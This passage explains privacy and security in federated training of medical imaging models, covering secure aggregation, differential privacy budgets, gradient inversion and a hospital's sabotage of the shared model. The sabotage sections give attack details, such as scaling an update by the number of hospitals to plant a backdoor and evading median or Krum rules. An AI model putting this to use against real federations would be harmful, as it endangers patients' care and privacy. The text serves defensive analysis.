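| Sum | 65 | 0 | 2,065, which becomes 65 |

The server learns that the total is 65, or 0.065, as before. It can't infer anything about hospital A from the number 307, because the masks made every value from 0 to 999 equally likely.

Real updates contain millions of numbers, so each pair of hospitals shares one short key and uses it to generate a mask for every parameter. If hospital C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the masks they share with C don't cancel. Practical protocols split the secrets into pieces and distribute them in advance, so that the remaining hospitals can reconstruct the missing masks.

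### What the total still reveals

An attacker can still try gradient inversion on the sum of the hospitals' updates. An ordinary search is harder because the sum combines updates from every hospital's images. But if each hospital takes only one training step, a malicious server that adds a layer of brightness thresholds to the model could separate some images, though it wouldn't know which hospital they came from.

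Hospitals can also collude with the server. If A and B do so, they can subtract their changes, which add up to 45, from the total of 65 and learn that C sent 20. In a federation of two, each hospital can do this alone, because it can work out the total from the new global model. Anyone who receives the finished model can attack it too. Hiding the updates also makes it harder to inspect them for sabotage.

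Homomorphic encryption is another way to hide individual updates. The hospitals encrypt their updates, the server adds them without decrypting them, and only the holder of the secret key can read the total. Encrypted updates take up more space and take longer to process, and someone has to guard the key. The key holder could also read any individual encrypted updates they obtained.

Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that decrypts and combines the hospitals' updates without letting the server's operator read them. It usually runs much faster than homomorphic encryption, but the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such processors by measuring, for example, how long computations take.

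None of these methods limits what the finished model reveals. According to *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, the predictions of a model trained under homomorphic encryption still reveal what it has learned.

### A limit on one patient's influence

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one patient. It does this by making the training process partly random. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the definition as

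$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon_{DP}}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by one patient's data, $M$ is the training process and $O$ is any set of possible results. In words, adding or removing one patient can raise the probability of any set of results to at most $e^{\varepsilon_{DP}}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance δ.

If δ is negligible, the privacy budget ε_DP also limits what an attacker can learn about whether a patient was in the training data. The odds that the patient was included can change by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7, at ε_DP = 1, and e⁸, or about 3,000, at ε_DP = 8. Suppose again that the training data include 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients, so the odds for any one person start at 1 to 99. The attacker's estimate of the probability that a person was included can then rise from 1% to at most 2.7%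 at ε_DP = 1 and 97% at ε_DP = 8. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and a real attacker may learn much less.

A safe δ should be well below one divided by the number of patients. Mohammadi and colleagues note that researchers often set δ to about one divided by the number of records, and they consider the resulting risk negligible. But a program that published each patient's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0.00001, and with 100,000 patients it would publish one record on average. Private training doesn't normally fail in this way.

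The simplest way to meet the definition is to add noise to a published number. For a count of patients, which one person can change by at most 1, it is enough to add bell-curve noise with standard deviation

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon_{DP}}$$

With ε_DP = 1 and δ = 0.00001, $s$ is about 4.8 patients. The anal cancer federation had 1,428 patients, 15 of whom received cisplatin. Noise of this size would hardly affect the total, but the cisplatin count could easily come out as 10 or 20.

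### Private training step by step

Training a network privately applies the same idea to gradients. In each step, the program:

1. picks a random batch of patients;
2. calculates a separate gradient for each patient;
3. clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed length $C$;
4. adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every parameter, and divides by the batch size;
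5. uses the result to adjust the model, and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

For a batch of $B$ patients with gradients $g_i$, the model receives

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\Big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of σ$C$ and σ is the noise multiplier. If $C$ is 1, gradients of length 0.5, 2 and 10 become 0.5, 1 and 1. The third patient, who may have an unusual disease, no longer has five times as much influence as the second.

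Every step gives an attacker another noisy view of the data, so the privacy losses add up. A thousand steps with a loss of 0.01 each have a total loss of at most 10. In practice, software called a privacy accountant calculates a smaller upper bound by accounting for the random choice of batches. The reduction is greater for large datasets, because a batch of 100 includes 10% of the patients in a set of 1,000 but only 0.1% of those in a set of 100,000. A small hospital therefore has to add more noise to keep the total loss within the same limit.

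The noise can be much larger than the gradients. In a network with 49.5 million parameters, with $C$ and σ both 1, the noise has a length of about 7,000, while the sum of 1,000 patients' gradients has a length of at most 1,000. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels over many steps. It works better if the network has fewer parameters to train or less left to learn.

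### Protecting an image, a patient or a hospital

Differential privacy protects whatever the program treats as one record. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models on five chest X-ray collections and clipped the gradient of each image. Their German collection has 193,361 images from 54,176 patients, or about 3.6 each. For a patient with four images, a budget of 1 per image could amount to a budget of 4, which raises the limit on how much the odds can change from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 55. To protect patients equally, the program would have to combine the gradients from each patient's images before clipping them.

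A differential privacy guarantee for individual patients doesn't protect information about the hospital as a whole. For example, the model may reveal that a hospital has an unusually high death rate without breaking the guarantee, because no single patient is responsible for that rate. To hide whether a hospital took part, the federation would have to clip the hospital's whole update and add enough noise to conceal it. In a federation of 20 hospitals, this would greatly reduce the model's accuracy, because the noise has to hide one contribution in 20 instead of one patient among thousands.

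Mohammadi and colleagues also describe private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), which could protect both patients and hospitals. Separate "teacher" models, each trained on different patients, vote on the labels of public images. PATE adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. One patient can change only one teacher's vote, and the same would be true of a whole hospital if each hospital trained one teacher. With 20 teachers, however, noise strong enough to hide one vote would often change the result when the vote was close.

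A federation also has to decide who adds the noise. If the server does it, the hospitals have to trust the server with their exact updates, or at least with their exact total. With secure aggregation, the hospitals can each add part of the noise instead. Three hospitals could each add noise with 58% of the required standard deviation, for a combined 100%. But if two of them colluded, they could subtract their own noise and leave only 58%.

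### What privacy costs in accuracy

Kaissis, Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, used their free software PriMIA to train a classifier for children's chest X-rays with federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy. The classifier performed about as well as models trained locally without these protections, and a gradient inversion attack failed to recover usable images. They also encrypted inference, so that a hospital could get a diagnosis without showing the image to the model's owner or seeing the model itself. The study shows that the methods can work together, but it tested them on only one fairly narrow task.

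A later federated chest X-ray experiment, *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022), tested privacy budgets of up to ε_DP = 10, and reconstruction failed at all of them. At ε_DP = 10, the weakest privacy setting, software predicting patients' sex from the reconstructed images had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and its age estimates were wrong by about 19 years on average. The researchers kept the batch-normalisation layers fixed, which generally makes reconstruction easier, so the failure is more convincing than it would otherwise be.

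Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, measured the loss in performance over a much wider range of privacy budgets. RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted by whether they needed immediate treatment. The liver collection has only 131 CT scans. The first two rows show the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and the last two show Dice scores.

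| Task | No privacy | ε_DP = 1 | ε_DP = 8 | ε_DP = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε_DP = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| Skin lesions | 0.517 | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.520 |
| Liver outline | 0.916 | 0.428 | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.912 |
| Liver tumour outline | 0.284 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.297 |

In the preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), the model trained on the largest dataset kept about 90% of its score at a privacy budget of ε_DP = 1, while the skin model lost most of its diagnostic ability. The liver model found hardly any tumours even at ε_DP = 20. It appeared to recover at a budget of a billion, but it was also poor at finding tumours without privacy protection, so this recovery doesn't make it suitable for patients. The loss of performance on small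 datasets matters because most medical AI approved in the United States was trained on fewer than 1,000 samples, according to a figure cited in the preprint.

Ziller and colleagues trained every network from random weights. They rejected pretraining on medical images because the finished model could leak data about the patients in the pretraining set. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested private pretraining as a possible solution. They compared five starting points for a network that detects four chest abnormalities and recognises films with no finding. The table gives the average AUROC across the five collections. The "lowest group" is whichever of five groups (men, women and three age bands) had the lowest AUROC in each collection.

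| Starting network | All patients: no privacy → ε_DP ≤ 1 | Lowest group: no privacy → ε_DP ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.639 → 0.521 | 0.612 → 0.498 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 → 0.668 | 0.790 → 0.613 |
| Web images without labels | 0.857 → 0.732 | 0.819 → 0.663 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 → 0.821 | 0.841 → 0.782 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 0.844 → 0.772 | 0.790 → 0.697 |

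Pretraining on chest X-rays reduced the performance lost to differential privacy. The difference was largest on a Vietnamese collection with 12,000 training images, where the AUROC at ε_DP ≤ 1 was 0.905 after X-ray pretraining and 0.594 after pretraining on labelled photographs.

However, the X-ray networks had already learned to recognise the same five labels before private training began. On the Vietnamese images, the best version used a privacy budget of only about 0.2, so it may have learned little from the patients whose data the guarantee protected. A hospital should compare such a model with the unmodified pretrained network, which would expose none of the hospital's own patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for the X-ray networks during private training, which may explain part of those networks' advantage.

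Private pretraining also protects the earlier patients, but less strongly. Its budget of 7.93 per image limits the change in odds to a factor of about 2,800. The final model still did better on average at ε_DP ≤ 1 than the models that started from photographs or web images.

Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a small set of added parameters, can also reduce the loss of AUROC caused by differential privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested it on two collections, where it roughly halved the loss at ε_DP ≤ 1 for the network pretrained on X-rays. The AUROC was 0.925 on the Vietnamese collection and 0.810 on the American one, compared with 0.943 and 0.835 without differential privacy.

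These results may not hold at a new hospital. When the researchers left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the X-ray network performed best on four of the five at ε_DP ≤ 1. On the fifth, which contained German images mostly from intensive care, its AUROC was 0.662, slightly below the 0.674 of the network pretrained on labelled photographs.

### Small patient groups

Private training tends to harm small groups because the noise stays the same size however few patients a group has. Suppose a batch contains 990 patients from a common group and 10 from a rare one, with every gradient clipped to length $C$. Noise of size $C$ is about 0.1% of the common group's maximum contribution, but 10% of the rare group's. Clipping worsens this if the model makes larger errors on the rare group, because those patients' gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more.

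Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that AUROC fell more for the lowest-scoring group than for patients overall with three of the five starting networks. With the private X-ray network, for example, it fell by 0.093 for the lowest-scoring group and 0.073 overall. That group was usually patients aged 70 or older. Group size alone probably doesn't explain this, since the median age in the German collection was 68, and performance also differed between age groups without differential privacy.

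A small gap between groups can be misleading. At ε_DP ≤ 1, the network trained from random initial weights had the smallest age gap (0.036), but its predictions were close to guessing for everyone. Researchers therefore need to report the accuracy of the worst-served group as well as the gap.

Other evidence is limited. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most medical studies of differential privacy don't examine subgroups, and that several of the studies that examine them report wider gaps. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite an earlier study of a large chest X-ray collection in which private training mostly didn't increase differences by age or sex. They couldn't test for differences by race or ethnicity in their own study because the data recorded neither.

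### Are large budgets worth anything?

Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider even budgets of 8 to 32 meaningless. This objection follows from the definition of differential privacy. At ε_DP = 20, the odds can change by a factor of almost 500 million, so the guarantee hardly limits membership inference by an attacker who already has a patient's scan and knows everything else about the training.

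The table shows the highest share of images that the best-informed attacker could reconstruct in theory. This attacker already has the target image and only has to match it to the model. Ziller and colleagues think this attacker is unrealistic, because someone with the scan gains little by attacking the model. They are more concerned about an attacker who wants to reconstruct unseen scans.

| Dataset | ε_DP = 1 | ε_DP = 8 | ε_DP = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε_DP = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) |
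|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 0.00% | 0.04% | 13.18% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0.03% | 1.22% | 22.30% | 100% |
| Liver CT | 1.66% | 17.96% | 74.24% | 100% |

The limits are lower for an attacker who lacks the target image but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails. At ε_DP = 20, for example, the limit for skin lesions falls from 22.30% to 0.78%.

The researchers then ran an actual attack by a malicious server that could choose the network's design and training settings. The server reconstructed every image when training used no differential privacy, but none at any privacy budget in the table, including a billion. They conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, since even a huge budget stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

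The 100% success rate without privacy depends on the server setting the batch size to one. With the real batch size of 3,328, the attack reconstructed fewer than 5% of RadImageNet images even without privacy. A hospital that refused to train on batches of one would therefore get much of the same protection. The attack counted as successful only if the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original was above 0.8, but a less accurate image might still reveal something about a patient.

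At ε_DP = 10⁹, the mathematical guarantee gives no meaningful protection, and the protection comes from noise that happened to defeat one attack. Like other noise-based defences, it has to be tested against adaptive attacks. For example, a malicious server could reduce the noise to a tenth by sending the same parameters 100 times and averaging the gradients it received for one image. In their preprint, Ziller and colleagues accept that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits, and they warn against choosing arbitrarily large budgets.

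They also underestimate the risk of membership inference for some medical datasets. An insurer or employer might already have someone's X-ray without knowing about a later diagnosis. At some of the EXAM sites, being in the data was enough to reveal a positive COVID-19 test. Where membership is sensitive, a federation needs a small privacy budget that covers all of a patient's images, even if this makes the model less accurate.

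A large privacy budget is still better than no noise if a smaller one would make the model useless. But the federation shouldn't describe a large budget to patients as a mathematical guarantee, and it should report which attacks it has tested.

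## Sabotage by a hospital that takes part in federated training

Every hospital in a federation receives the shared model and sends updates to it. A dishonest employee at one hospital, or an intruder in its network, can therefore use the model to design adversarial examples and can send an update that corrupts the model for the other hospitals.

### Attacks with the shared model

Unlike a vendor, a federation has to share its model's parameters with its members. Anyone who controls the training computer at one hospital can therefore run a white-box attack such as PGD on the model that the other hospitals will use. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides the hospitals' updates but not the model. A hospital that leaves the federation also keeps its last copy of the model, which would make a very good surrogate for attacking later versions.

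*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such an attacker could do. The researchers simulated five hospitals training a model together for 50 rounds. The model used CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They left CLIP's image network unchanged and trained only the final layers, which classify the images. They used three public image collections: PathMNIST (bowel tissue, nine classes), OrganAMNIST (organs on CT, 11 classes) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells, eight classes).

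The study compared federated averaging with three variants. FedProx penalises a hospital's model for moving far from the global one. FedBN lets each hospital keep its own batch-normalisation layers, and FedPer lets each keep its own final layers. The attacker had the parameters held by one hospital and changed each pixel of the test images by up to 0.01, which is about two and a half grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy before the attack and under PGD.

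| Method | OrganAMNIST | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 90.1% → 77.0% | 84.7% → 37.8% | 59.0% → 3.7% |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 5.6% | 75.5% → 5.0% | 46.0% → 0.1% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 2.8% | 72.9% → 1.5% | 41.7% → 0.0% |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 0.8% | 75.8% → 0.1% | 46.0% → 0.0% |

A better attack would probably have done more damage. PGD's ten steps of 0.0006 add up to only 0.006, so it could not use the whole perturbation budget. This may be why FGSM, which takes a single full-sized step, harmed the averaged model more than PGD did on CT images, reducing its accuracy to 66.3%.

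The attacks altered images at the time of diagnosis, which doesn't affect training. Their effect can therefore be explained without Fime and colleagues' claim that perturbations made at one hospital spread through the averaging. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on pooled data for comparison, so it doesn't show that federated training makes a model easier to fool.

The table also does not show which method is safest. When the researchers trained the whole network on the CT images, the order reversed: under the same attack, FedBN was 96.4% accurate and the averaged model only 5.2%. The attack's success rate on the averaged model was just 8.8%, so that model had probably failed before the attack.

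### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

A hospital can corrupt the shared model by training on poisoned data or by manipulating the update it sends. Poisoning the data requires access only to the images or labels, whereas an attacker who controls the training software can send any numbers as the update.

Poisoning the data is a weaker attack than writing the update directly, because the update still has to come from real training. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update directly could report a gradient of 1,000.

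Suppose five hospitals of equal size send changes to one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The fifth wants the average to come out at −1.2. The honest changes add up to 4.0, so it sends 5 × (−1.2) − 4.0 = −10. With $K$ hospitals and a desired change $v$, the attacker sends

$$u_{\text{att}} = K v - \sum_{k \neq \text{att}} u_k$$

The attacker can't see the other hospitals' updates, but these are usually small late in training, so sending $K$ times the desired change produces roughly that change in the global model. To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains a backdoored copy of the global model, subtracts the global model from it and sends the difference multiplied by $K$. After averaging, all the hospitals receive a model close to the backdoored copy.

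Even an update of normal size can have too much influence if the server accepts the image count each hospital reports without verification. In the earlier example of hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, the smallest has a weight of 0.1. If it claimed 91,000 images, its weight would be 0.91. The server can't count the files, so the hospitals would have to agree on the numbers in advance or set a maximum weight.

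### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

The median sorts the values for each parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For each update $u_i$, it calculates

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

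where $N_i$ contains the $K - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$, and $f$ is the number of attackers the federation wants to withstand. Krum then uses the single update with the lowest score and ignores all the others.

With five hospitals and one possible attacker, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. In this example, four hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for a single parameter, and the attacker sends −10. An update of 1.0 is nearest to the other 1.0 and to either 0.9 or 1.1, so its score is 0.01. The update of −10 has a score of about 240. The table shows what each rule returns when the other four hospitals send these values.

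| Rule | Fifth hospital sends −10 | Fifth hospital sends 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.20 | 1.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Discarding any value more than two standard deviations from the mean fails in a small federation, because the attacker's value also increases the standard deviation. Among five values, none can be more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the first column, the standard deviation is 4.40 and −10 lies 8.80 below the mean, almost exactly two standard deviations. Even −1,000 would not be discarded.

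Norm bounding measures the length of each whole update and shortens any that exceeds a limit. The server then averages the updates as usual.

These rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided a collection of small everyday photographs unevenly among 1,000 participants. Accuracy was 86.6% with the plain average, and the trimmed mean and norm bounding matched it. The median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum's selection and averages the chosen updates, reached 86.2%. Each participant had only about 50 photographs, and Krum used one participant's update per round, so the loss might be smaller among hospitals with thousands of images each. Computing time is not a serious obstacle for hospitals, because Krum needs only 190 comparisons for 20 of them, far fewer than for thousands of phones.

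### The honest outlier

The 3.0 in the table could also come from an honest hospital with unusual patients, such as a children's hospital. The average of 1.4 would then reflect those patients, but the median and Krum would still return 1.0, as they did with the saboteur. The server receives only the updates, which aren't enough to determine why one hospital's differ from the rest.

Combining hospitals' updates by their median instead of their average can defeat the purpose of the federation for rare diseases. Suppose one of ten hospitals treats nearly all the patients with a rare cancer, and a certain parameter matters only for recognising it. In each round, that hospital sends a change of 1.0 and the other nine send 0. Averaging these changes moves the parameter by 0.1 per round, but taking the median leaves it unchanged however long training lasts, so the model may never learn to recognise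 the cancer.

If every hospital had a few of these patients, all ten would send small changes in the same direction and the median would keep them. The danger is therefore greatest where a disease is concentrated in specialist centres or a minority group lives near one hospital. As with targeted poisoning, overall accuracy could hide the harm, and the recent medical experiments do little to measure it. Fime and colleagues, for example, reported how attacks affected each collection as a whole, but not separate groups of patients.

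Differences between honest hospitals can also hide small malicious changes, as *GuardFed* (2025), a paper on a defence for federated learning, notes. Suppose the four honest hospitals send 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. Their average is still 1.0, but the fifth hospital can now set the median anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 by sending that value. With the closely grouped values in the table, it couldn't move the median at all. In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", which uses this weakness, the attacker estimates the average and spread of the honest updates, then sends a value that is slightly off in a harmful direction but well within the normal range.

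A server could instead test each hospital's update on its own trusted images and reject any update that makes the model worse. *GuardFed* describes several methods of this kind. Someone has to collect those images in one place, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and the collection has to include the rare patients. Otherwise the server might reject an update that helps them because it slightly reduces accuracy for everyone else. A backdoored update could still pass the test.

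### A backdoor test on medical images

Fime and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors in their five-hospital federation. The table shows results for the setting they call weak, with accuracy on clean images before and after poisoning, followed by the attack success rate.

| Method | OrganAMNIST | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 90.1% → 33.2%; 70.8% | 84.7% → 18.7%; 99.93% | 59.0% → 32.1%; 100% |
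| FedProx | 76.1% → 61.3%; 50.2% | 75.5% → 76.0%; 50.7% | 46.0% → 45.0%; 99.8% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 44.7%; 49.9% | 72.9% → 39.5%; 49.1% | 41.7% → 41.2%; 99.6% |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 40.6%; 0% | 75.8% → 82.2%; 9.4% | 46.0% → 32.1%; 100% |

The headline rates of 99.93% and 100% under plain averaging came from models that had stopped working, and any hospital that tested such a model would reject it. On TissueMNIST, the averaged model and FedPer had the same clean accuracy, 32.07%, as they would if both gave every image the attacker's label.

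The results for FedProx and FedBN on TissueMNIST are more worrying, because their clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less and the trigger worked almost every time. Even without poisoning, however, these models classified fewer than half the images correctly.

The results for FedPer are hard to explain. As Fime and colleagues describe it, each hospital keeps its own final layers and the rest of the network never changes. If so, hospitals would share no trained parameters, and a malicious hospital could not affect the others' models. That fits the 0% on OrganAMNIST and the 9.4% on PathMNIST, which is roughly what guessing among nine classes would give, but not the 100% on TissueMNIST, where the training may have failed.

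The article doesn't state how many of the five hospitals were malicious in this test, what the trigger looked like or how many images contained it. It names three attack strengths, but the averaged model's results are identical at all three.

The images are another limitation. The standard versions of these collections contain images of 28 × 28 pixels, which the researchers enlarged to 224 × 224. Much of the detail that a pathologist uses is missing at 28 × 28, and a small mark takes up a far larger share of the picture than it would of a full-size scan. The study shows that a backdoor can spread through federated training on medical images, but its success rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on clinical images.

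### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Many experiments assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for manipulated updates. At these levels, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point if the server used a robust rule.

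The paper also describes plain averaging as "highly robust" at these levels, but its introduction reports that manipulated updates lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. The detailed results show a loss of only about two points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

These percentages don't fit hospitals well, because a single malicious hospital would be 1.4% of the 71-site glioblastoma federation and 5% of a federation of 20. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore discuss organisations such as hospitals and banks separately. In a simulation with 50 such organisations, data poisoning had no effect even under plain averaging, whether the poisoned records were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations.

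They didn't test manipulated updates in this setting because they consider them impractical. Hospitals have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would risk prosecution. They also argue that known data breaches were brief and only stole information, whereas an attacker would have to stay in the system for a long time. But an enlarged update can replace the global model in one round, so an attacker who arrived near the end of training might not need to stay long.

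The results for phones also depend on the server choosing only a small fraction of phones in each round, so that most rounds include no attacker. Under plain averaging, one manipulated update from a chosen phone is enough to ruin the model. Hospitals lack this protection because they normally take part in every round.

The same problem affects a more recent study, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It simulated 100 participants with uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections, and the server picked ten at random in each round. Backdoors were less reliable than in idealised tests, and some badly damaged the model's accuracy on ordinary data. The researchers calculate that a given participant has only a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row, but a hospital in a typical medical federation takes part in every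 round.

Chen and colleagues still found that backdoors are a real threat. One of their datasets, Texas100, comes from hospital discharge records. Three of the attacks worked poorly on it, but EdgeCase, which targets unusual inputs, remained effective. Honest hospitals also have the least data on unusual cases with which to correct a medical model.

Both papers are convincing about phones, and the data-poisoning result probably carries over to hospitals if the attacker only wants to reduce accuracy. If one of ten equal hospitals relabelled all its pneumonia patients as healthy, the model's typical score for a pneumonia patient would fall from 0.9 to about 0.81, still well above a threshold of 0.5. But if that hospital put a trigger on all its images, it would have poisoned 10% of the training data. Poisoning that share gave the COVID-19 model described earlier a backdoor that worked 99% of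 the time, although that experiment used ordinary rather than federated training. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in federated learning despite state-of-the-art defences.

In one of the hypothetical scenarios described by Abtahi and colleagues, a compromised institution makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers. They estimate that the attack would take more than a year to detect, and suggest that staff watch for hospitals whose local models disagree with the rest. Nobody has tested this proposal, and it would also flag honest hospitals that have unusual patients.

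For a medical federation, the possibility of even one malicious hospital matters more than the percentage of hospitals that are malicious. That possibility depends on how well each hospital protects its training computer and on who would gain from an attack.

### Privacy against inspection

All the robust rules described above need the individual updates, and secure aggregation hides those from the server. In the five-hospital example, the server would see only the total, −6. It might detect that the total was unusual, but it couldn't remove the bad update or tell which hospital had sent it.

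According to Chen and colleagues, researchers who design attacks with enlarged updates often assume that secure aggregation will hide those updates. This assumption often fails, since five of the nine industrial platforms in their survey don't offer secure aggregation. Only three of the 14 industrial and academic platforms surveyed list a robust aggregation rule. IBM FL and Flower list both a robust rule and secure aggregation, but this doesn't mean that the two can work together.

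A federation can try to get around the conflict by applying the robust rule to encrypted updates. ShieldFL, for example, measures how closely the directions of encrypted updates match. Addition is fairly easy under homomorphic encryption, but sorting and comparing are much slower. A median over ten million parameters would need ten million encrypted sorts, whereas comparing the directions of each pair among 20 updates gives only 190 results. Many of these designs divide the work between two servers, neither of which can read the updates alone, so privacy depends on the servers not colluding. The rule can also still penalize an honest hospital whose update is unusual, because encryption doesn't change how the rule treats outliers.

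Each hospital could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the length of its hidden update is within an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the update. The proof has to cover every parameter, so it can take a lot of computation for a large network. A limit is fairer to unusual hospitals than the median, because their updates still count, up to the limit. But a harmful update can also be within the limit. If the limit is 1, one of five equal hospitals can move the average by at most 0.2 per round, which could still add up to 10 over 50 rounds.

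Hospitals could also form groups and use secure aggregation within each group. The server would then compare only the group totals. With 20 hospitals in five groups of four, taking the median of the totals could exclude a group that contained a saboteur. But it would also exclude that group's three honest hospitals, and each hospital's update would be hidden among four instead of 20.

### A ledger for model updates

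*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) proposes a system for health care in which the server screens hospitals' updates for outliers and combines the rest with a robust rule. The server then stores a hash of the updates on a blockchain, a permanent shared ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed, so anyone can later check that an update is the one the hospital submitted.

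The ledger doesn't show whether an update was poisoned, since a poisoned update also gets a valid hash. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between screening and privacy, because the server has to read every update to screen it.

The researchers tested the system on 569 breast tumour records divided among ten simulated hospitals, with about 40 training records each. They report that label flipping reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 82%, and that the defence raised it to 92.8%. Other parts of the evaluation are not measurements. They write that attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values", and for the detection results they write "we adopt expected detection scores".

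One of those detection scores, the article's 90% for label flipping using Krum and a similarity filter, also conflicts with the method. The filter flags any hospital whose update's similarity in direction to the average update is more than two standard deviations below the mean similarity. Among ten hospitals, at most one can fall that low. The article measured the damage with two attackers among ten hospitals, and at that rate the filter alone could catch no more than half of the attackers in a round.

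The article also gives two different estimates of the public ledger's cost, about $0.05 per round in one place and $1.51 in another. The higher figure is the $15.11 cost of four entries divided by ten rounds. The design calls for one entry per round, which would cost about $3.78. A hospital could afford any of these amounts, so cost is not the main objection.

Each hospital also has a trust score, with a penalty of 0.1 for a suspicious update and a reward of 0.05 for a normal one. If the system simply adds and subtracts these, a hospital flagged in more than a third of the rounds will steadily lose trust. An honest hospital with unusual patients could be flagged that often, and the permanent record would make it look like a repeat offender.

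### Clipping and noise against backdoors

Differential privacy also uses clipping and noise, but the usual version protects individual patients and does not restrain a malicious hospital. If each hospital clips its own patients' gradients and adds its own noise, a malicious one can skip both steps.

Clipping by the server is more useful because it applies to the hospital's whole update. If the server limited changes to 1.5 in the five-hospital example, the −10 would become −1.5 and the average would be 0.5 instead of −1.2. The honest change of 3.0 from the hospital with unusual patients would become 1.5, giving an average of 1.1, so those patients would still have some influence. An attacker could respond by sending a small malicious change in every round. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, this kind of clipping (norm bounding) kept the loss of accuracy below five points over 5,000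 rounds, but only 0.1% of participants were malicious and the attacks did not include backdoors.

Noise can hide a faint backdoor, but it partly cancels out over many rounds, while a steady malicious shift accumulates. Over 100 rounds, a shift of 0.2 per round adds up to 20, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per round typically adds up to about 10. Honest training may counteract the shift, though probably not if the trigger never appears in the other hospitals' images.

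Differential privacy limits sabotage if the server adds enough noise to hide whether a hospital took part. Suppose a particular backdoor would arise by accident in 1% of training runs without the malicious hospital. At ε_DP = 1, that hospital could raise the figure to at most about 2.7%, whatever updates it sent. At ε_DP = 8, the calculated limit would exceed 100% and so be meaningless. However, the noise needed for ε_DP = 1 would greatly reduce the accuracy of a small federation's model.

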